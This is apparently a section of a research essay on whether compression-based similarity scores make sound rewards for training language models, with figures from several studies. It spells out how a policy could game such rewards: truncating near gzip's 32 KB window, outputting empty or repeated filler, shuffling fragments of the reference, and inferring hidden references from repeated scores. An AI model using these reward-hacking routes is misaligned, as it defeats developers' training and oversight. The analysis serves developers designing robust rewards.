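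For a reward, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. The strings v and w are close but look unrelated to a real compressor, so a reward based on one would be too low. A policy gains nothing from producing such pairs, but it can gain from the opposite error. Suppose a candidate and a reference both contain the first 10,000 digits of π. Because gzip cannot predict the digits, it needs more than 4,000 bytes to encode them the first time, but it saves nearly all of those bytes when the digits occur again. The two texts therefore seem to share over 4,000 bytes of information, although a few lines of code would print the digits. Any regularity that a compressor misses can inflate the reward in this way if both texts contain it, and ordinary prose is full of regularities that gzip misses.

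### How far real compressors differ

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) directly compares gzip with a language model as compressors of short texts. Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, summarised the main ideas of 87 recent deep-learning papers. The researchers measured each summary's size under gzip and its code length under GLM 5.3, a language model with public weights. They had removed papers that the models in their study could recall from the title alone, so memorised papers are unlikely to explain the result.

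| Encoding | Median size in bits | Approximate bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 10,008 | 8 |
| gzip | 5,712 | 4.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 1,147 | 0.9 |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages gzip, which had to compress each summary without any earlier text to refer back to. But gzip's fixed header and trailer account for only 144 bits, and its fastest setting gave 5,832 bits instead of 5,712. GLM 5.3 was given a general prompt asking for a deep-learning research idea, with no hint about the particular paper, so most of the model's advantage must come from what it learned in training about English and machine learning.

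None of these figures includes the size of the compressor itself. This hardly matters for gzip, which is a small program, but a language model's weights can take up many gigabytes, and each gigabyte is 8 billion bits. GLM 5.3 saves about 4,600 bits per summary compared with gzip, so it would have to encode about 1.7 million summaries to make up for each gigabyte of its weights. The 1,147 bits is therefore an upper bound on the complexity of x given the model, not on K(x).

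This affects what "ideal" means for a short text. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for all texts. A constant of several gigabytes is negligible for long enough texts, but it is far larger than a 1,251-byte summary. A developer can reasonably leave the model's size out of a reward, because the same model scores every candidate. But the reward then has no single correct value to approximate, because the value depends on the knowledge built into the compressor.

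A better compressor, such as a language model, also gives less credit for matching text that any writer on the subject would have produced. Suppose the candidate and reference share a stock phrase of 50 characters, which is 4% of a typical summary. Gzip needs about as many bits for this phrase as for any other 50 characters, so matching it earns about 4% of the possible reward. A language model might predict most of the phrase from its first words and need only 15 bits for it out of 1,147, or 1.3%.

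### The parallel limit for mutual information

Mutual information does not depend on Kolmogorov complexity, but it runs into a statistical limit instead. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that take N sample pairs and return a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound has to be correct with a probability of at least 99%, whatever source the pairs come from. McAllester and Stratos prove that, for N of 50 or more, any such method will with a probability of at least 96% return no more than

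2 ln N + 5

The unit here is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A thousand pairs are therefore enough to certify at most 27 bits, and a million at most 47. Doubling the sample raises the ceiling by only 2 bits, so certifying 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion pairs.

The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. Suppose a developer collects a thousand texts and no two are the same. The source might be able to produce endlessly many different texts, or it might draw from a fixed stock of 100 million equally likely ones. A thousand draws from that stock would contain no repeat about 99.5% of the time, so the sample can't reliably distinguish the two cases. If the stock is fixed, naming one text takes only 26.6 bits, so a text can share at most 26.6 bits of information with anything else. A method that must be correct for every source has to allow for this case.

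This undermines Xu and colleagues' guarantee for estimated scores, which limits the gain from manipulation to 2ε if the estimator is always within ε of the true value. Suppose an estimator reports an average of 300 bits on a million pairs. Without assumptions about the source, a developer can certify at most 47 of those bits, and so cannot rule out an overestimate of 253 bits. Justifying any smaller ε requires assumptions about the texts.

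For large estimates, McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating two quantities separately, the code length of one variable alone and its code length given the other, and subtracting the second from the first. Computing L(y) − L(y|x) with a language model and averaging over many texts does this. Each code length is an upper bound that a modest sample can estimate well, but the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound in either direction. Suppose the ideal code lengths for a reference are 1,000 bits alone and 940 bits given the candidate, so the true saving is 60 bits. If the model needs 1,100 and 960 bits, the score is 140 bits. The extra 80 bits arise because the candidate makes up for gaps in the model's knowledge, for instance by showing it the usual format of the references.

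Robertson and Koyejo extend the theorem to the whole family of f-mutual information, in which a function f determines how the measure weighs departures from independence. For estimators that use only how often each pair occurs in the sample, the ceiling is

f(M)/M + (1 − 1/M) · f(0), with M = 2kN²

where a larger k makes the ceiling hold with a higher probability. For ordinary mutual information, f(t) is t ln t and the ceiling comes to ln M, which again grows only with the logarithm of N. For the version based on total variation distance, f(t) is ½|t − 1| and the ceiling is 1 − 1/M. This measure can never exceed 1 anyway, so the ceiling is practically no restriction, even for a small sample.

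In practice, Robertson and Koyejo estimate this version from how often a model correctly identifies pairs of texts from the same source and how often it correctly identifies pairs from different sources. The score is the sum of these two proportions minus 1. Proportions are easy to estimate, and the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

A bounded measure has its own drawback as a reward. Suppose each task is to describe one of M equally likely items, and both texts make clear which item it is. The table shows how the two measures grow with M.

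| Number of items | Mutual information | Total variation version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 0.999999 |

Once a text contains enough to identify its source, further detail hardly raises the bounded score, so a vague summary that mentions two distinctive names could score almost as well as a precise one. Neither measure tests whether a text is true. Robertson and Koyejo note that their mechanism measures information shared with peers, "not correctness".

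### What an ideal compressor would still get wrong

Suppose a developer had a perfect compressor. The reference text is about 330 words on how to use a medicine, and it includes the sentence "It is safe to take this with alcohol." One candidate copies the whole text but changes "is safe" to "is not safe" in that sentence. Another candidate is an accurate paraphrase. If the reference is right, the copy could mislead a reader on the most important point, while the paraphrase is as good as the original.

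The sizes in the table are illustrative, based on each text compressing to about 1,000 bytes with gzip and 1,800 bits with an ideal compressor that has a good model of English.

| Candidate | Compressor | Added size given the reference | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with "not" inserted | gzip | 13 bytes | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Accurate paraphrase | gzip | 850 bytes | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Copy with "not" inserted | Ideal | 20 bits | 0.01 | 0.99 |
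| Accurate paraphrase | Ideal | 700 bits | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The ideal compressor does much better on the paraphrase because it can use the shared meaning. It still has to encode the writer's choice of words, because there are a great many ways to say the same thing in 330 words. The negation takes about 8 bits for its position and a few more for the word itself. Better compression can't make the negation take many bits, because "insert 'not' after the word 'is' in this sentence" is a short description of the difference. Universality also requires this result, because counting the bits needed to describe inserted and deleted words is an admissible way to measure distance.

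Training on this reward would do very little to remove negations, although it would not specifically favour them, since an exact copy scores slightly higher. Getting a decisive fact wrong lowers the reward by about 0.01, while paraphrasing the facts lowers it by 0.39 or more. Training would therefore mostly push the policy to match the reference's wording.

The reward does not distinguish corrections from errors either. Suppose the reference is wrong and the medicine is dangerous with alcohol. Then the copy with "not" is the better text, but it still scores 0.01 lower than the copy that repeats the mistake. A similarity score measures how much two texts have in common, so the developer has to establish by other means that the reference is true and useful.

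An obvious remedy is to count only the bits that describe the core idea. Wen and colleagues do something like this in the main part of *Priced Guidance*. A language model writes multiple-choice questions about a paper's idea and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, which is given a summary of the idea, then picks the answers. Each answer adds as many bits as a token of the same probability would, so an answer the first model rated likely adds few bits. The process ends when the first model proposes an idea that matches the original in its central object and defining mechanism. GLM 5.3 needed a median of 102 bits for this, against 1,147 to encode the summary word for word. More than 90% of the summary's code length therefore went on wording and on details beyond the core idea.

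With such a measure, the paraphrase would lose almost nothing. But something has to decide whether two ideas match, and *Priced Guidance* used another language model, GPT-5.5, as the judge. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to exploit the judge, though they noticed no manipulation more serious than some vague phrasing in the proposed ideas. So a measure of this kind shares the weaknesses of LLM judges, which compression was supposed to avoid.

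### Why hardly any proxy is unhackable

Similarity, like many other proxy rewards, falls short of what developers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimise without limit. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. A proxy is therefore hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. A policy that outputs the copy with "not" and one that outputs the paraphrase are such a pair, both for gzip and for the ideal compressor.

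A proxy that ranks all texts correctly may not be enough, because a language model samples its outputs with probabilities that training adjusts, and its reward is an average over those outputs. The proxy in this example ranks three texts in the right order.

| Policy | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes the good text | 10 | 10 |
| Always writes the decent text | 8 | 3 |
| Always writes the bad text | 0 | 0 |
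| Writes the good and the bad text equally often | 5 | 5 |

A policy that is always decent has higher true quality than one that is good half the time and bad the other half, but the proxy ranks it lower. The proxy puts good, decent and bad in the right order but gets the distances between them wrong, which is enough to make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the true reward is not constant and a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant, and therefore useless, or if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This remains true if we consider only policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

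More proxies can be unhackable if there are only finitely many policies. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms. If the true values of the rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts every room as 1 is unhackable. If the values are 1, 1.5 and 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the first two rooms (worth 2.5) than for cleaning only the third (worth 3). A simplified reward is safe in this setting as long as the differences it leaves out are small enough.

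A compression-based reward gives every bit the same value, much like the proxy that counts every room as 1. But in the medicine text, the 20 bits that encode "not" matter more than the 700 bits that encode the choice of words. The differences that the reward ignores are therefore not small, even with a perfect compressor.

The theorem applies equally to BLEU, learned reward models and almost any other score a developer could compute, so it does not show that compression is a worse choice than the alternatives. It is also strict by design, because one misordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They conclude that to prevent reward hacking, developers must restrict the set of possible policies, limit how far they optimise, or stop optimising a reward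 altogether.

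## How can real compressors be exploited?

Real compressors find only certain kinds of repetition, and only within the limits of their memory. For example, gzip misses even an exact copy if the original is more than 32 KB back in the file. Training can lead a policy to exploit these limits without any knowledge of them, because it reinforces whatever scores well. Compression distances withstand noise and disguise in several studies, but mostly in settings where someone wants similar files to look different. A policy is instead rewarded when its text looks similar.

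### How three compressors find repetition

gzip reads a text from left to right and looks for strings that already occurred in the previous 32 KB. In "the doctor saw the doctor", it writes out the first 15 characters, then replaces the last ten with a pointer that means "go back 15 characters and copy 10". One pointer can copy at most 258 characters, so a long repeated passage needs several. A second step, Huffman coding, gives short codes to common characters and pointers and longer codes to rare ones. According to Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, most popular compression programs descend from LZ77, the algorithm behind gzip's pointers.

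bzip2 rearranges the text before coding it. It takes a block of up to 900 KB and forms every rotation of it, moving one character at a time from the front to the back. Then it sorts the rotations alphabetically and keeps only the last character of each. Rotations that begin with "octor" stand together after sorting, and most of them end in "d", so the output contains long runs of the same letter, which take little space. (The decoder can reverse the whole procedure.) Cebrián Ramos (2007), in *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification*, works through the string "drdobbsdrdobbs", which becomes "oobbrrssddddbb". Each letter now stands next to its twin from the other half of the string.

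PPM, short for "prediction by partial matching", predicts each character from the few characters before it, called the context. It counts which characters have followed each context so far. If "docto" has always been followed by "r", PPM gives "r" a high probability, and arithmetic coding then stores it in a fraction of a bit. If a context is new, PPM falls back on a shorter one. It works like a very simple language model that starts with no knowledge of English and learns only from the file it is compressing. Researchers who compute the NCD often use a variant called PPMZ.

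### The conditions for a "normal" compressor

Cilibrasi and Vitanyi prove that the NCD has the basic properties of a distance if its compressor is "normal", meaning that it meets four conditions to within an error that grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (Borbely, 2015) tests these conditions for bzip2, PPMZ, zlib (a software library that uses gzip's method) and lzma (a relative of gzip with a much longer memory), on files as large as 51 MB.

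| Condition | Formula | Meaning | Borbely's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotency | C(xx) = C(x) | A second copy costs nothing | All four compressors fail |
| Monotonicity | C(xy) ≥ C(x) | Adding text never shrinks the compressed file | No problem in initial tests |
| Symmetry | C(xy) = C(yx) | The order of the texts does not matter | Mostly small but erratic differences |
| Distributivity | C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz) | Two texts that both resemble a third also resemble each other | No problem in initial tests |

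The failures of idempotency come from how the programs encode the second copy of a repeated text. gzip needs a new pointer for every 258 characters of the copy, PPM uses a fraction of a bit for each character, and bzip2 has to encode the duplicate of each letter. This extra output grows in proportion to the text's length, much faster than the logarithm of that length. In Borbely's tests, PPMZ and lzma came much closer to idempotency than bzip2 and zlib.

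Idempotency is probably the most important condition for a reward because it guarantees that a perfect match gets the highest score. The examples below show that the other conditions can also fail, even if they hold on most ordinary files.

### Copies that lie out of reach

*Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (2005) showed that the distance from a text to itself, which should be close to 0, depends heavily on the text's size. Cebrián Ramos, one of its authors, gives more detail on the measurements, which were made on the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of books, papers, program code and other files.

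| Compressor | Self-distance within the size limit | Self-distance beyond it | Limit for both texts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 0 to 0.1 | About 0.9, rising to 1 | 64 KB |
| bzip2, largest blocks | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.9 | 900 KB |
| PPMZ | At most 0.104 | No such limit | None |

With gzip the change is abrupt once the text is longer than the 32 KB window. Every passage in the second copy is then too far from the same passage in the first for gzip to match them. A post on Digital Humanities Now describes the effect on a historical corpus, where the longest text, about 39,000 words, had a gzip distance of 0.97458 from itself.

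Suppose a reference is 40 KB long, or about 7,000 words, and compresses to 16 KB. The scorer puts the candidate first and the reference after it. If the candidate is an exact copy, every match lies 40 KB back, beyond gzip's 32 KB range, so the reward is 0.1 or less. Cutting the copy to its first 31 KB brings every match within range and raises the reward to about 0.75. A policy trained on this reward would learn to stop just before the 32 KB limit, whatever the last 9 KB of the reference contained.

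This example also breaks the rule that two texts close to a third must be close to each other. Two copies of the full reference are each a distance of 0.25 from the excerpt when the excerpt comes first, but at least 0.9 from each other.

Window size does not explain every failure. *Information Distance* reports self-distances for the mitochondrial DNA of various species: 0.002 to 0.006 with PPMZ, "considerably worse" with bzip2, and between 0.5 and 1 with gzip. Yet a mammal's mitochondrial genome has only about 17,000 bases, so the first copy should fit within gzip's window. A likely reason is that gzip checks only a limited number of earlier positions for each match, to save time. DNA has four letters, so any three-letter string occurs hundreds of times in such a genome, and gzip may stop searching before it reaches the copy.

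Borbely shows how much these limits matter in practice. She used the NCD to assign 500 malicious Android apps, some over 10 MB, to one of four families by their distance to a single known example of each. The NCD was right for 59.7% of the apps with lzma and 44.4% with PPMZ, but it did little better than guessing with zlib (33.3%) and bzip2 (29.8%). When the known examples were all smaller than 200 KB, accuracy rose to 82.5% with lzma and 75.4% with bzip2, but fell to 29.2% with zlib.

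Borbely also tried cutting the two files into chunks and alternating them to bring similar parts closer together. This and a related method raised bzip2's best result on the original task from 29.8% to 52.2%. In a reward, simple alternation would favour candidates that put shared material where the reference does, which has little to do with quality.

A developer can avoid most of this problem by choosing a compressor with a larger window. *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (Alshahwan, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used 7-zip, which can search up to 4 GB and gave self-distances close to 0. Most chatbot answers fit in gzip's window anyway, but the limit matters for long reports and for summaries scored against a long source document.

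### Order and position

The NCD formula uses C(xy), with the candidate first, but C(yx) would be equally reasonable. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi expected gzip and PPMZ to be slightly asymmetric, because a compressor that has adapted to one text must "unlearn" its patterns when the next begins. They expected almost perfect symmetry from bzip2, which sorts the whole block at once. Borbely's measurements only partly agree. The results for zlib and lzma looked promising, but the differences between C(xy) and C(yx) for bzip2 and PPMZ varied too much to show a trend. For most pairs, the difference stayed below the logarithm of the combined size.

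Such differences are too small for a policy to gain much on ordinary pairs of texts. But a candidate can make the order matter by exploiting gzip's 32 KB window. Suppose a 40 KB candidate and a 20 KB reference open with the same 5 KB passage. gzip misses the match if the candidate comes first, because the two copies are then 40 KB apart, but finds it if the reference comes first, because they are then only 20 KB apart. Finding the match raises the reward by about 0.12. If the policy's text always came first, the policy could get the same 0.12 by moving the passage to the end of its answer, where it might make no sense.

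Cilibrasi and Vitanyi mention a suggestion to compress the concatenated inputs in both orders and use the smaller size, which is the better estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. In a reward, this would give the policy the higher of two scores, so a cautious developer would use the larger size instead.

### Short answers and fixed overhead

When gzip compresses two texts together, it adds its 18 bytes of header and trailer only once, so the formula counts them as shared information. Two unrelated texts therefore get a reward of about 0.02 if each has 1,000 bytes of real content, and 18/118, or 0.15, if each has 100 bytes. If each has only a few bytes, this overhead accounts for most of the reward.

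Suppose the reference is the word "no". gzip needs 22 bytes for "no", 23 for "yes" and 25 for "yesno", so the wrong answer "yes" has a distance of (25 − 22) / 23 = 0.13 and a reward of 1 − 0.13 = 0.87. The right answer gets 0.91. A policy could get the same 0.91 by writing nothing, because gzip turns an empty file into 20 bytes, which gives a distance of (22 − 20) / 22 = 0.09.

Subtracting the 18 bytes helps but does not remove all the overhead. As *Reconstructing corrupt deflated files* (2011) explains, each packet of data in gzip's format can either use a predefined table of codes or include its own. An included table can take dozens of bytes. When gzip compresses two English texts of a few hundred characters together, they can share one table. The score counts the saved bytes as similarity, although they reflect little more than English letter frequencies.

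### Cheap filler

Repetitive padding barely lowers a candidate's NCD reward, unlike padding with new material. Suppose a reference compresses to 1,000 bytes, and a candidate copies it in full and then repeats one sentence many times. If the candidate compresses to 1,050 bytes and the two together to 1,060, the distance is (1,060 − 1,000) / 1,050 = 0.057. The reward is then 0.94, compared with about 0.99 for an unpadded copy of the reference.

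If a pointer takes two bytes and copies 258 characters, 25 pointers take only 50 bytes but add 6,450 characters of repeated text, or roughly 1,000 words. The same amount of varied but irrelevant prose might take 2,600 bytes, which would lower the reward to about 0.28. The NCD therefore penalises irrelevant information but hardly penalises length itself, although a reader would probably find a thousand words of one repeated sentence worse than a thousand words of digression.

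If the NCD is the whole reward, a policy gains nothing by adding such filler, because the filler slightly lowers the reward. But if the reward has a second part that gives longer answers higher scores, as a learned reward model may, the policy could use repetition to raise that score while barely reducing the measured similarity.

With PPM, repetition can raise the similarity score. In one common version, a character that has followed its context once gets a probability of 1/2 the next time and takes one bit to encode. After nine occurrences, its probability is 9/10 and it takes 0.15 bits. So if a phrase is likely to appear in the reference, a policy can repeat it nine times, and the reference will then take fewer bits to encode than if the policy had used the phrase once. The reward rises as long as the candidate's compressed size stays below the reference's. Repetition also worked against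 older surface metrics, but here it works because the compressor assigns the repeated phrase a higher probability.

### Fragments in any order

gzip can only match strings of at least three characters, and they have to be identical, down to spelling, capital letters and punctuation. Cebrián Ramos gives an extreme example of what it misses. Serbian uses both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a compressor finds almost nothing in common between the two versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, even though the words are the same. Their NCD is close to 1.

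Gzip compresses a repeated string about equally well wherever the earlier copy appears in its window, so a policy can exploit this by rearranging the reference's phrases in any order. The table assumes a reference of 3,000 characters that compresses to 1,200 bytes, candidates of the same compressed size, and three bytes for each pointer. The paraphrase has the same reward as in the earlier example about medicine and alcohol.

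| Candidate | Extra bytes when compressed with the reference | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 36 | 0.97 |
| Pieces of 200 characters, shuffled | 45 | 0.96 |
| Pieces of 50 characters, shuffled | 180 | 0.85 |
| Pieces of 10 characters, shuffled | 900 | 0.25 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 1,020 | 0.15 |

A text made of shuffled 50-character pieces of the reference breaks off mid-sentence about every eight words and is nearly unreadable, but it still scores far above a good paraphrase. BLEU would also give it a high score, about 0.80 if each piece is eight words long, because the candidate would match all of the single words, 7/8 of the pairs, 6/8 of the triples and 5/8 of the four-word sequences.

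To produce such a text, a policy has to find or predict the reference's exact phrases. In summarisation, it can copy them from the source article. In other tasks, it can use stock phrases and standard formatting, since gzip gives almost full credit for matching these, whereas a language model gives less.

### What repeated scores reveal about a hidden reference

Hiding the reference from the policy does not fully protect it, because the score depends on which strings the candidate shares with the reference. If a candidate contains one more phrase from the reference, the compressed joint file gets smaller and the reward rises. Someone who can submit many guesses and see each score can gradually reconstruct the hidden text by keeping and extending the guesses that raised the score.

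In 2012 the security researchers Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong presented CRIME, an attack that used this leak against encrypted web traffic. Browsers could then compress a web request before encrypting it. The request contained a secret cookie that identified the logged-in user, and an attacker could make the browser add guesses at the cookie to the same request. Encryption hides a request's content but not its length, so the attacker could tell from the length which guesses resembled the cookie. Browser makers then turned this compression off. Kelsey had described the underlying problem ten years before CRIME in *Compression and Information Leakage of Plaintext*. As recently as 2026, Bäumer and Brinkmann used shared compression to recover text from SSH, a protocol for remote logins.

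Training a policy repeatedly on the same prompts has a similar effect to an attack like this, without any planning by the policy, because the updates favour the phrases that earned more reward.

A rough calculation shows how fast this could happen. With a reference of 1,000 compressed bytes, the reward can take about 1,000 different values, so each score reveals at most 10 bits. The reference contains 8,000 bits from gzip's point of view, but perhaps only 1,600 from that of a policy that already knows English well. At least 160 scored candidates would then be necessary to reveal all of it. If the policy writes 16 candidates per prompt, that is ten visits to the same prompt, and real training would surely need more, because it uses the scores much less efficiently. A single pass over the data can therefore reveal only a small part of each reference, while dozens of passes might reveal a lot.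 (Developers can also renew the references from time to time.)

### Contests where people gamed compressed size

People have found loopholes in compressed size when there was money to win. *Coding challenge goes wrong* (Toohey, 2025) retells a dispute from 2001. Mike Goldman had offered $5,000 to anyone who could compress a file of random data, with the decompressor counted as part of the compressed size. He had good reason to expect that nobody would win, because there are far fewer short files than long ones. No program can therefore shrink more than a tiny fraction of all possible files, and a random file is almost certainly not one of them.

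Patrick Craig asked whether the compressed data could consist of several files, and Goldman agreed. Craig then cut the random file of 3,145,728 bytes into about 200 pieces, leaving out one character at each cut. The "decompressor", a 156-byte script, joined the pieces and put the missing character back between them. The pieces and the script totaled 3,145,684 bytes, 44 fewer than the original. Goldman refused to pay, arguing that Craig had only moved data into another part of the file system. Craig eventually withdrew the claim.

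Goldman was right that the information had moved into the file system. Recording 200 positions in a file of three million bytes takes about 15 bits per position, nearly twice the 8 bits saved by removing each character. The file system stored those positions as the lengths of the pieces, and the rules did not count those lengths.

A scoring system for text can have the same kind of gap. If it removes formatting before compression, or cuts off everything after a certain length, a policy can put anything in the removed parts without affecting its score, even though a reader in a chat would still see them.

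The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia text, guards against a different loophole. A program that contained the whole text could "compress" it to a single byte. The rule, quoted by the programming podcast CoRecursive, therefore counts the program as well as the compressed file, and their combined size must stay below about 110 million bytes. Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark has a similar rule and ranks programs on the same text, but without the prize's tight limits on computing. Hurwitz and colleagues report that gzip reaches about 323 MB on this benchmark and the best entry about 97 MB, including the programs.

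A similarity reward has no such rule for the policy. The scorer compresses only the candidate and the reference, so it doesn't count the information stored in the policy's weights. A policy that has memorised the references can therefore score well by reproducing them, just as a decompressor can reproduce a test file stored inside it.

### Resistance to noise

Cebrián Ramos tested how the NCD reacts when random characters replace part of a text. One experiment compared Poe's "The Raven" with "The Fall of the House of Usher" and added more and more noise to the second. In a curve fitted to the results, the distance rises by 0.04 when 10% of the characters are random and by 0.09 when half are. Another experiment used the NCD to sort books by several authors, including Shakespeare, Machiavelli and Agatha Christie, into a tree of similarities. This tree got worse only slowly as the noise increased,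 while trees of mammals based on their DNA got worse faster.

These results are less reassuring for a reward than they seem, because different works usually start at a distance close to 1, where noise can hardly push them further apart. Noise can reduce the reward for a close match much more. If a candidate copies the reference but replaces one character in every ten with a random one, gzip can only match pieces of about nine characters, and the shuffling example suggests that most of the reward would disappear. A few typing errors per page would do little harm, but a different spelling convention or way of writing names could lower the reward more than it should.

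The distance curve for "The Raven" also peaks when the text is partly random and then falls slightly, so pure noise ends up about 0.01 closer than the half-random version. Cebrián Ramos found the same pattern in texts, DNA and music, though not in images of faces. The effect is small, but a policy whose text has little in common with the reference could sometimes increase its reward by making the text worse.

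Granados, Koroutchev and Rodríguez (2025) removed words from texts, rather than adding noise, and then sorted the texts with a compression-based method. In strongly structured collections, the results got worse as the researchers destroyed more of the structure. The compressor must therefore have used how the words were arranged as well as the words themselves. This slightly favours compression over a simple count of shared words.

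### Resistance to disguise

The most impressive results come from malware detection. Alshahwan and colleagues measured the distance from each program to 100 known malicious and 100 known harmless ones, and trained a standard classifier on these distances. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless programs. It outperformed all 59 commercial and open-source antivirus programs tested on the same malware. When the malware came from dates spread over almost two years instead of eight consecutive days, accuracy was still 95.2%.

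But much of this success did not depend on similarity. Malware authors often compress or encrypt their programs to hide them, which makes the files harder to compress further. A classifier that used only how much each file shrank, without comparing files, reached 95.6% on the first collection. Its score fell to 91.1% on the more varied collection, so comparing files helped more there.

Alshahwan and colleagues also work out what it would take to evade the NCD by adding material. If a file x is part of a larger file x′, the distance between them is about

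1 − C(x)/C(x′)

An attacker has to double the compressed size of known malware to reach a distance of 0.5 from it, and that distance may still look suspicious. Adding random junk would double the size, but the larger file would spread less easily. The alternative is to rewrite a large share of the program. The same formula offers much less protection when the goal is to look similar, because a copy of the reference keeps half the maximum reward even after unrelated text has doubled its compressed size.

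Hurwitz and colleagues used a collection of Android malware to compare compression-based methods with three standard classifiers that used counts of four-byte strings. The compression-based methods were more accurate by up to 27 percentage points when only a few examples of each class were available. This suggests that a compressor picks up longer or more varied matches than a fixed string length allows, but nobody in this experiment altered the files in response to the score.

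Cebrián Ramos helped develop AC, a plagiarism detector for program code. The original plan was to build it around the NCD, but the finished version lets teachers combine the NCD with several other measures. AC marks unusually small distances for inspection, and the teacher decides whether there was plagiarism, because two students may have written similar programs without copying.

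## How well do compression measures judge text that nobody is optimising?

On ordinary text, compression measures do about as well as counting shared words. They are good at recognising the topic of a news story but worse at telling praise from complaint. As a score for machine translation, the NCD roughly matches BLEU, and both fall well short of metrics that use more knowledge of language. Compressibility is an unreliable sign of machine writing, which is more compressible than human writing in some kinds of text and less in others. Better compressors help only a little. Language models compress text far better than gzip but give unpredictable distances.

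### Sorting texts by topic with gzip

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, used gzip to sort texts into categories, such as news stories about sport or business. Their method needs labelled examples but no training:

1. Compute the NCD between the new text and every labelled text.
2. Find the k labelled texts at the smallest distances. The main experiments use k = 2.
3. Give the new text the most common label among those k.

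The idea is that texts in the same category share more strings. For example, after a news item about a tiny flying robot, another item about such a robot adds fewer bytes to the compressed file than one about a swimmer's gold medal.

On AG News, a collection of short news items in four categories, the gzip method classified 93.7% of items correctly. BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, got 94.4% after further training on the same labelled items. A version of the method that compared only the lengths of the texts got 27.5%, little better than guessing, so length does not explain gzip's result. Gzip also beat BERT on each of five collections unlike BERT's original training data, including news in Swahili and Kinyarwanda. The version published in 2023, *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, attracted a lot of attention because a few lines of code around an old file compressor seemed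 to rival a neural network.

### How the scoring treated ties

With k = 2, the two nearest texts often have different labels, and a real classifier has to choose one. Ken Schutte, who reimplemented the method, found that the published evaluation instead counted such a tie as correct if either label was right.

Sinai (2023), in *gzip knn*, measured the effect on the 7,600 test items in AG News. Both neighbours had the right label for 6,003 items, and only one had it for another 1,117. Counting all of these as correct gives the published accuracy of 93.7%. Breaking the ties at random would get about half of them right, which lowers accuracy to 86.3% and moves gzip from third to eleventh place among 14 methods. Sinai raised accuracy to 90.0% with ten neighbours and a better rule for ties, but a standard classifier based on weighted word counts reached 92.1%.

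Schutte's *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn* also gives results using only the nearest text, which avoids ties. The table shows them beside the figures Jiang and colleagues published.

| Collection | gzip, as published | gzip, nearest text only | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 97.0% | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| Yahoo Answers | 63.8% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
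| 20News (online discussions) | 68.5% | 60.7% | 86.8% |
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Kirundi news | 90.5% | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| Swahili news | 92.7% | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| Sogou news (Chinese in Roman letters) | 97.5% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

The last four rows show collections on which gzip had seemed to beat BERT, and its lead disappears on all of them. The fifth such collection, in Filipino, is not a valid test. The published code loaded the data with every test text also in the training set, so gzip only had to find the copy. The Kirundi collection has a similar problem, with 631 of its 698 distinct test texts (90.4%) also in the training set.

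### Comparison with counting words

For a reward, a surface metric is a more relevant comparison than BERT. Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, kept the nearest-neighbour method but replaced the NCD with a simple distance that ignores word order. It considers only words of more than three letters, divides the number that the two texts share by the number that occur in either, and subtracts the result from 1.

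With ties scored fairly, this distance averaged 74.4% accuracy over seven collections, compared with 73.0% for gzip. A classifier trained on weighted word counts reached 87.8%, close to BERT's 88.1%.

Gzip had looked especially strong with few labelled examples, and its advantage over BERT there is partly real. With five examples per category, it still beat BERT on Swahili news, by 42.6% to 39.6%. But the word-overlap distance did better, at 53.8%, and the trained word-count classifier reached 63.9%.

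In their 2026 survey, Hurwitz and colleagues repeated the comparison on AG News with several compressors and ways of using them. The best compression-based method reached 34.4% with one example per category, against 31.4% for the best conventional classifier. With the full training set, the conventional classifier led by 92.7% to 90.6%. Each figure is the best of many configurations, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse.

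With more than one example per category, the best compression-based method in the survey built a model of each category from the training texts instead of using the NCD. It chose the category whose model compressed the new text to the fewest bytes. For a given text, that category also saves the most bytes, so the method is closer to PMI than to a normalised distance.

Among normalised distances, the choice of formula seems to matter little on ordinary text. The survey describes several alternatives to the NCD that differ only in what they divide the saved bytes by, and all of them gave very similar results in earlier experiments. Under optimisation, the divisor determines whether a policy gains by deleting useful material or by writing a short excerpt. Measures that would reward quite different behaviour in training can therefore score nearly the same on an agreement test.

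### Topic is easier than quality

Most of these collections test for topic, which largely determines a text's vocabulary. A reward has to separate good answers to a prompt from bad ones, and both usually share a topic.

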